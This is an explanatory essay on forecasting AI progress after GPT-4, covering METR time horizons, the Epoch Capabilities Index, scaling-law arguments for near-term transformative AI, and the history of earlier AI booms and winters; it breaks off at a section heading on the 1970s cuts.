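# Forecasting AI Progress after GPT-4 and the Risk of Another AI Winter

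## What is being forecast and how AI progress is measured

AI forecasting means estimating how fast artificial intelligence will improve and what effects that will have. AI has had booms before, followed by "AI winters", when funding and interest fell. The current dispute over AI progress dates from 14 March 2023, when the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that answers questions and writes text and computer code.

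Some researchers saw GPT-4 as an early sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, reported their first experiments with the model in March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute ended the letter by looking forward to a long "AI summer", in which society would enjoy the systems it already had and take time to adapt. The letter drew 31,810 signatures.

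Others thought AI was at the peak of a bubble. William Eden forecast a new winter, and *The Prospect of an AI Winter* (Grunewald, 2023) took up his forecast the same month. In September, *Are We Due for an AI Winter?* (Carchidi, 2023) returned to an earlier worry that the US Department of Defense was unprepared for a slowdown in AI development.

### How a language model improves

A large language model works by predicting text. It takes a passage, gives a probability to every word fragment (called a token) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Its predictions depend on its parameters, usually billions of numbers that the developer sets by training.

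The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicted each token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The parameters come to hold whatever grammar, knowledge or reasoning helps with prediction, without anyone writing in facts or rules. Models generally do better with more parameters, more text and more computation, and practitioners call increasing these scaling. For example, *Interpreting ECI*, a page listing scores behind the research organisation Epoch AI's index of AI capability, shows that Meta's Llama 2 solved 17% of a set of school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) at 7 billion parameters, 34% at 13 billion and 70% at 70 billion.

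In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming well because a program can check the answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used it to build its R1 model on the same base model as its earlier V3. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mock mathematics competition problems, V3 scored 16% and R1, released a month later, scored 53%.

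Part of that gain came instead from the long chains of reasoning that R1 writes out before it answers. Extra computation at the time of use can raise a score without further training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 22% on the same mock competition when it answered directly, 47% when allowed about 16,000 tokens for thinking, and 58% with about 64,000. The drawback is that the user pays for the thinking with every question, while training is a one-time expense for the developer.

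A shortage of new text would hurt pretraining first, and the other two methods might still improve models a lot. So the prediction that one method will stop producing gains is a weaker claim than the prediction that models will stop improving.

### Capabilities, money and social change

An AI winter, as Glover defines it in *What Is AI Winter?*, is a period of sharply reduced funding for AI research and reduced interest in it. Carchidi instead uses the term for a slowdown or stagnation in the technology itself. A clearer name for that is a stall, meaning a large, lasting fall in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, regardless of funding.

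AI investment can fall while AI progress continues, and progress can stall while investment holds up. Grunewald defined an AI winter as a fall of 50% or more in yearly global AI investment. In a comment under *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, he granted that investment could fall that far and AI could still transform society within the next five years. This is plausible because, after a crash in share prices, companies could still use the chips they had already bought and researchers could still find cheaper methods. Investors could also keep funding AI through a stall in progress if the existing models earned enough.

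Social and economic change is a separate forecasting question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes the date a capability first exists from the date firms use it widely and the date it measurably shifts productivity, jobs or security. The report's historical example is electricity in American manufacturing, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

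Electrification also suggests that a stall in AI capabilities would not by itself end AI's effect on the economy, since factories were still gaining from electricity long after the basic invention. The analogy is debatable, because software reaches its users over the internet. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable systems might help speed up their own adoption.

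### Why dates for AGI do not line up

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often use measurable versions of this definition, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial share of cognitive work. Because the definition depends on a system's effect on society, a system could pass every test of ability and still not count if firms or governments kept it out of use.

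Most definitions of AGI are based on ability, but they require very different levels of it. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. A stricter definition requires matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues instead score models across ten areas of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on their scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

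Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so opinions about technology alone probably don't explain the 69-year gap. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

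In early 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction website, gave a median date of about 2033 for AGI, but under criteria that set a lower bar than many common definitions. The gap between that date and the survey's 2047 doesn't by itself show that Metaculus users are more optimistic, because the two forecasts had different targets and were made in different years. It is more useful to compare answers to the same question over time.

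### The time horizon

Forecasters also need a record of progress so far, and ordinary benchmarks provide a poor one. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and it stops distinguishing between the best models once they solve nearly all the problems. METR, a research non-profit, addressed this by measuring tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate, which is 50% by default.

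*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Another, rewriting a program that tests share-trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, were timed on most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. (A geometric mean averages the logarithms, so one very slow attempt counts for less.) Where no usable time existed, researchers estimated one. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks,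 29% of which rely on an expert's estimate of the human time.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's results. METR assumes that the probability of success p on a task of length t follows

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

and a fitting program finds the h and β that best match the record of successes and failures. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate by rearranging the formula. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the horizon is

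$$t_{80}=h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, its odds of success fall from 4 to 1 on 3.1-hour tasks to even on 16-hour tasks, a drop of ln 4, or 1.386, in log odds. The longer tasks are 5.16 times as long, which is 2.37 doublings, so the log odds fall by about 0.585 per doubling (1.386 / 2.37). This corresponds to a β of 0.845 in the formula above. Each doubling therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 0.56, and the curve predicts 64% success on eight-hour tasks and 36% on 32-hour tasks.

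The same arithmetic gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but that figure is unreliable. METR explains on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could substantially change the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from even. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project,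 such as a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced insider would often be quicker.

Estimates for the strongest models are imprecise because few tasks are long enough to test them. METR says the margin of error is usually a factor of two in either direction. The estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a measured horizon of 12 hours. When METR's analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, even though the change improved its results. The model's unexpected failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which lengthened the estimated horizon. METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks.

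Doublings of the horizon can also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty barely rises for tasks of between two and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than the standard ones did. They do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, which is not built into the method because the fitting does not use release dates.

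### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI has since raised the number of benchmarks to 41. The central equation resembles METR's:

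$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Unlike METR's method, which takes difficulties as inputs, this one estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that most closely reproduce all the scores.

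This works because the tests overlap. GPT-4 scored 92% on the school arithmetic problems and 1% on the mock competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of mathematics problems. The competition scores show that GPT-5 is better but not by how much, because GPT-4's score is so close to zero. Models that came out in between scored 7%, 38% or 84% on the same problems, and their results help measure the gap.

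Epoch AI arbitrarily set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at about 125.7. The scale has no maximum, and scores are not percentages of human ability or of anything else, so only the differences between them are meaningful. A ten-point gain is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though its effect on any particular test depends on the starting point. Between 130 and 140, scores on the mock competition rise from under 10% to around 70%, while scores on the arithmetic problems barely change because GPT-4 had already solved almost all of them.

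When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart, which implies nearly five doublings, or a 29-fold increase in time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian estimate GPT-4's horizon at four minutes, and GPT-5's is 137 minutes, or 34 times as long. The two ratios agree well, but they are hardly independent because the five-point rule was derived from models of the same period.

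Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can capture what a model can do, and chose one for simplicity. In their results, several Claude models did better than that number predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Comparing models with people is even harder because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, as the post *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which inflates its score.

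Steady progress appears as a straight line on the ECI and as a constant doubling time on METR's chart. A stall would flatten the line and lengthen the doubling time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found makes the doubling time harder to interpret, because a small gain in ability can raise a model's time horizon from two minutes to 30. GPT-4, at four minutes, was just inside that stretch, so some of the growth in horizons soon after it reflects how METR measures them as well as improvement in the models.

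## The case for transformative change within a few years

The case for expecting transformative AI within a few years extends the trends in these measures, and in the resources behind them, a little further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of it in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors turned a similar view into a month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027*. Anthropic gave a more guarded version in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026. The argument has five steps:

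1. A language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more parameters, text and computation.
2. These inputs, and the efficiency with which developers use them, are growing very fast.
3. Measured capabilities rise along with the inputs.
4. If the trend continues, AI will soon complete tasks that take a skilled person weeks or months.
5. AI systems can then do much of the work of AI research, which speeds up progress further.

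Steps 1 to 3 are regularities researchers have observed so far. Step 4 is an extrapolation, and step 5 is a conjecture about what such systems could do.

### How prediction error falls with scale

In 2022 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reported the results in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, where they fitted this formula:

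$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token on average. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict every word of a passage. A and B set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little text. The exponents a and b set how quickly those two losses shrink as N and D grow.

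Suppose a and b are both 0.3. Increasing the parameters tenfold then halves the second term but leaves the third unchanged, so a developer who enlarges only the model soon gains little. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so with ten times the compute, the developer can increase parameters and text about 3.2-fold each, which shrinks both terms by 29%. Progress along this curve is regular, but each further 29% reduction takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

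The formula predicts loss but does not predict whether a model can prove a theorem or repair a program. It also covers only pretraining, while much of the improvement since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models think longer. Evidence that capabilities keep rising therefore has to come from testing the models.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner estimates how many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each source of improvement adds per year, and then sums them. Addition works because the underlying gains multiply. A developer who has three times the compute and uses it three times as efficiently gets the equivalent of about nine times the compute. Each threefold gain counts as roughly half an order of magnitude, so the two together add about one.

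He found that training compute for leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half, mainly because companies spent more. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train in 2019, and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He measured algorithmic progress on the same scale, counting a new method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the compute as one order of magnitude of "effective compute". In image recognition, efficiency measured this way improved by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, though with wider margins of error.

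Together these rates give one order of magnitude a year, or a 10,000-fold increase over four years. Aschenbrenner's figure for the four years after GPT-4 is 100,000-fold. His best guess for algorithms was two orders of magnitude, so his figure requires three more from computing. He thought three orders of magnitude from computing were plausible by the end of 2027 and two were very likely. The tenfold difference between the two totals would have a much smaller effect on the loss. With exponents of 0.3, a 10,000-fold increase would cut the part of the loss above E to 25% of its earlier level, and a 100,000-fold increase would cut it to 18%.

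To estimate the effect of such an increase, Aschenbrenner looked back at the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute, plus algorithmic improvements worth another one or two orders of magnitude. Models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to outscoring most high-school students on exams, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027. Translating compute into ability is the loosest part of his method, because school ages are an analogy and equal multiples of compute need not bring equally useful gains.

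His third source of improvement was better use of the models, which he called "unhobbling". A model performs below its potential when it has to answer at once, without tools or notes, and does better when it can reason step by step, search, run programs and check its work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's higher score on the mock competition when it had time to think is an example. Aschenbrenner left unhobbling off his main chart of effective compute, but he relied on it to predict that chatbots would become agents able to work like remote employees.

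He also cited MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, as a reason to trust the trend over its doubters. In 2021 the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the researchers who made the benchmark thought that bigger models alone would not be enough. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. He acknowledged that a shortage of internet text could make models plateau, but quoted a podcast in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the shortage would not block progress.

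### The record since GPT-4

METR's time horizons are the most direct evidence that capabilities have kept rising. The first four values below come from the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the larger set of tasks.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
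| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (METR's test) | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

The individual estimates are uncertain. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's older tasks and 214 on the enlarged set. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation (a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve), which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 predate the correction and are probably somewhat high. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long tasks are more likely than the short ones to have human times that were guessed, not measured.

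Even so, these errors have little effect on the growth rate over several years. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Mythos Preview three years later, which is 8.1 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8.5 hours, the doubling time becomes five months, and if it was 55 hours, 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift all the models together without changing the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that the reanalysis did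 not test.

Growth was also fast beyond the easy stretch between two and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch, and the four doublings from Sonnet to Mythos Preview took about 13 months.

Published doubling times range from three to seven months, mainly because analysts start from different years. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025 and suspected that the pace had risen in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. METR's January 2026 table gave 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic uses a round figure of four months.

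The recent speed-up may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute. Developers could quickly multiply the compute they used for reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total, but after that they can increase it only about as fast as the total grows.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar rise without depending on METR's tasks. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Growth since then has been fairly steady, at about 14 or 15 points a year. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to Astra took 13 months.

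Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025 with 50 mathematics problems, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on this version. The two problem sets differ, but the corrections could hardly account for such a large rise.

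ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Scores can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In September Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. Only the 62.7% is comparable with other developers' results.

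In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* found a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, excellent at extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. The same month, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the finding that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

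### From hours to months

A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4 doublings. That is about 14 months at four months per doubling and 24 months at seven. Counting from METR's test in March 2026, a model would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2027 or early 2028. The uncertainty in the starting point matters about as much as the doubling time:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
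|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |

These dates are for a 50% chance of success, and a manager might want better odds before handing over a month of work. A model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours needs 5.8 doublings to reach 167 hours at that success rate. That would take 23 months at the faster pace and 40 at the slower one.

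The ECI can be used to roughly check how far the trend had come by September. If the horizon doubles with every five ECI points, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 implies a horizon 10.6 times as long, or 24 to 38 hours depending on which of GPT-5's two measurements is used. Six months of growth from 16 hours would give 45 hours if the horizon doubled every four months and 29 hours if it doubled every seven. The check can't distinguish between these two rates, particularly because the five-point rule comes from older models.

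Ho and colleagues extrapolated a version of the index directly and projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. These weeks seem to count all 24 hours of each day, because the paper's formula converts the projected score to about 1,900 hours, which is nearly a year of 40-hour weeks. The paper gives a doubling time of about five months in its text and about four in a footnote.

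*AI 2027* gave some weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the task length that models can handle takes less time than the last. The intuition is that someone who can manage a month-long project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, models would go from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks in 12 months instead of 14. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40. METR tested a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates in this way, on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that an ordinary exponential fitted much better.

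The meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, so a month-long task has to be a single piece of work whose parts depend on each other. METR (2026) called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because the tasks in its tests are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could produce quite different trends.

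### From long tasks to AI research

AI research is largely programming, running experiments and interpreting results, which are similar to the tasks METR uses. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the field's productivity could more than double if every human researcher had ten digital engineers that could complete several-week projects alone. The resulting models would be better at research, which could start an intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating because AI systems improve their successors.

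*AI 2027* describes this process at a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 its coding agents make algorithmic progress 50% faster. By March 2027 it is running hundreds of thousands of copies of a model that programs better than any person. Progress is then only about four times as fast as without AI, because experiments still take computing time and extra programmers add less and less. Later models also take over choosing the experiments, and by the end of 2027 the company has systems far more capable than any human researcher.

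The scenario therefore depends on AI acquiring research judgement as well as programming skill. Anthropic's evidence is much stronger for programming skill. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But people set the goal and the scoring method for this test, and Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in Claude's ability to choose goals.

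Anthropic replies that progress comes mostly from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and rarely from a brilliant new idea. It adds that even if people had to keep choosing the direction, each researcher could oversee far more work than before. I find the second reply stronger because it holds even if AI's judgement never improves.

 

Tests of judgement are less encouraging so far. For its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Agents also do worse on a company's own research than METR's horizons might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Some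 forecasters nevertheless think the feedback has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

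Even after AI research is automated, more would have to happen before society changed. Amodei tried to describe those later steps in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He thought they might make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He also expected experiments, regulation and human habits to slow them down.

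### What the argument would lose if a step failed

If loss stopped falling predictably with scale, Aschenbrenner's sum would no longer support a forecast, because nothing would connect compute to expected ability. METR's and Epoch AI's records would still hold, since neither method assumes a scaling law. Developers could still use reinforcement learning and longer thinking, but they would have no equally well-established formula for predicting how much those methods could improve models.

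Slower growth in inputs would mostly delay progress. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year instead of a whole one, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years instead of four. The forecast of transformative change within a few years would then be wrong, even though every relationship between inputs and capabilities still held.

The link between inputs and measured capability could hold even if the measurements are misleading. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. If so, the 2027 and 2028 dates would apply to self-contained, automatically scored tasks, and the dates for ordinary jobs would be later by an unknown amount. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

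The extrapolation to month-long tasks could fail without any warning in the data. METR rejects a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no slowing. But it also notes that the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. Anthropic considers a levelling-off possible but unlikely, and expects major changes even if capabilities froze. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use in a security project. If capabilities levelled off, effects like these would still support the case for major change, but the trend would no longer be a reason to expect AI to take over month-long projects.

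If the conjecture about AI research were wrong but the rest of the case held, the case would lose the intelligence explosion and the late-2027 ending of *AI 2027*. The forecast of a one-month horizon would still stand, because the doubling times of four and seven months come from a period when people did most of the research. Benaich (2026) observes in *The State of AI Report 2026* that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement.

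## What happened in earlier AI booms and winters

AI had two booms before the present one. The first began in the mid-1950s and faded in the early 1970s, and the second lasted for most of the 1980s. Each time, early successes persuaded governments to fund more ambitious work, and they cut funding when that work fell short. The second downturn hurt most of the field, but historians disagree about whether the first did. Several kinds of AI kept improving through both downturns.

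### Early promises

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later founded the leading AI laboratories, at Stanford, MIT and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. They favoured symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules of logic.

Several early AI researchers expected very fast progress. Newell and Simon predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 Simon wrote that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation.

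In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh explains why the field relied on such promises. AI researchers needed large, expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so they had to persuade a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was close. Their main sponsor was the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to deliver particular results. This gave researchers great freedom, but a change of policy at ARPA could hurt all the best-known laboratories at once.

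### The end of funding for machine translation

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its support. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that used a 250-word vocabulary to translate a few dozen hand-picked Russian sentences. Over the next decade the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for attempts to translate ordinary scientific articles. In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies.

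ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody would soon. In tests with physics articles, readers of unedited machine translations were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When the Georgetown researchers tried to produce usable translations in 1962, after eight years of work, they needed people to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

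ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed machine translation. One federal translation service had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent about $13 million a year on all its translation, so even a perfect program could not have saved it more than that.

The committee estimated that federal agencies had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) thinks the true figure for American machine translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because much of the Air Force's contribution probably paid for computer equipment. He also criticises the committee for comparing general-purpose systems, some of them still experimental, with the 1954 demonstration, which was designed to translate a few particular sentences.

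ALPAC wanted research on language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, which uses computers to study language. ALPAC estimated that the government had been spending $2 million a year. Pierce wanted the work done on a reasonably large scale because experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

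Most funding for machine translation nevertheless stopped for about a decade, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) reported that only a few American institutions still had projects. The decline had started before the ALPAC report, though. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Work at the University of Texas continued until 1975. The report therefore seems to have hastened and prolonged the decline.

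### Technical limits of the early methods

The main alternative to symbolic AI was the neural network, a program or device that learns by adjusting numerical weights. Large language models are neural networks too. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron with US military funding. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, and it learned to classify images by raising or lowering the weights after each example.

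In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer of adjustable weights could not recognise many patterns, however long its training. A small case shows why. Such a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It then needs weights that satisfy four conditions:

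$$w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad 0\le\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

The first two conditions make the sum of the weights greater than 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so the sum exceeds θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all the conditions.

Researchers knew that extra layers would remove this limit, but they had no good way to train them. Interest in neural networks collapsed, and AI textbooks largely dropped the subject. They covered symbolic AI, which Minsky favoured and which kept its funding for several more years.

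Symbolic AI had a different weakness. Many of its programs solved problems by searching through possible sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. Researchers called this combinatorial explosion. A faster computer helps little, because in this example ten times the speed allows only one more step.

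Researchers could avoid the explosion by making the problem smaller. In 1971 Terry Winograd of MIT presented SHRDLU, which answered questions in English about a simulated table of coloured blocks. The program could work out which block the word "it" referred to and explain its own earlier actions. Researchers hoped that the same techniques would lead to general understanding of language. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted SHRDLU's famous dialogue and that the program had never worked reliably, even with blocks.

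### The cuts of the 1970s

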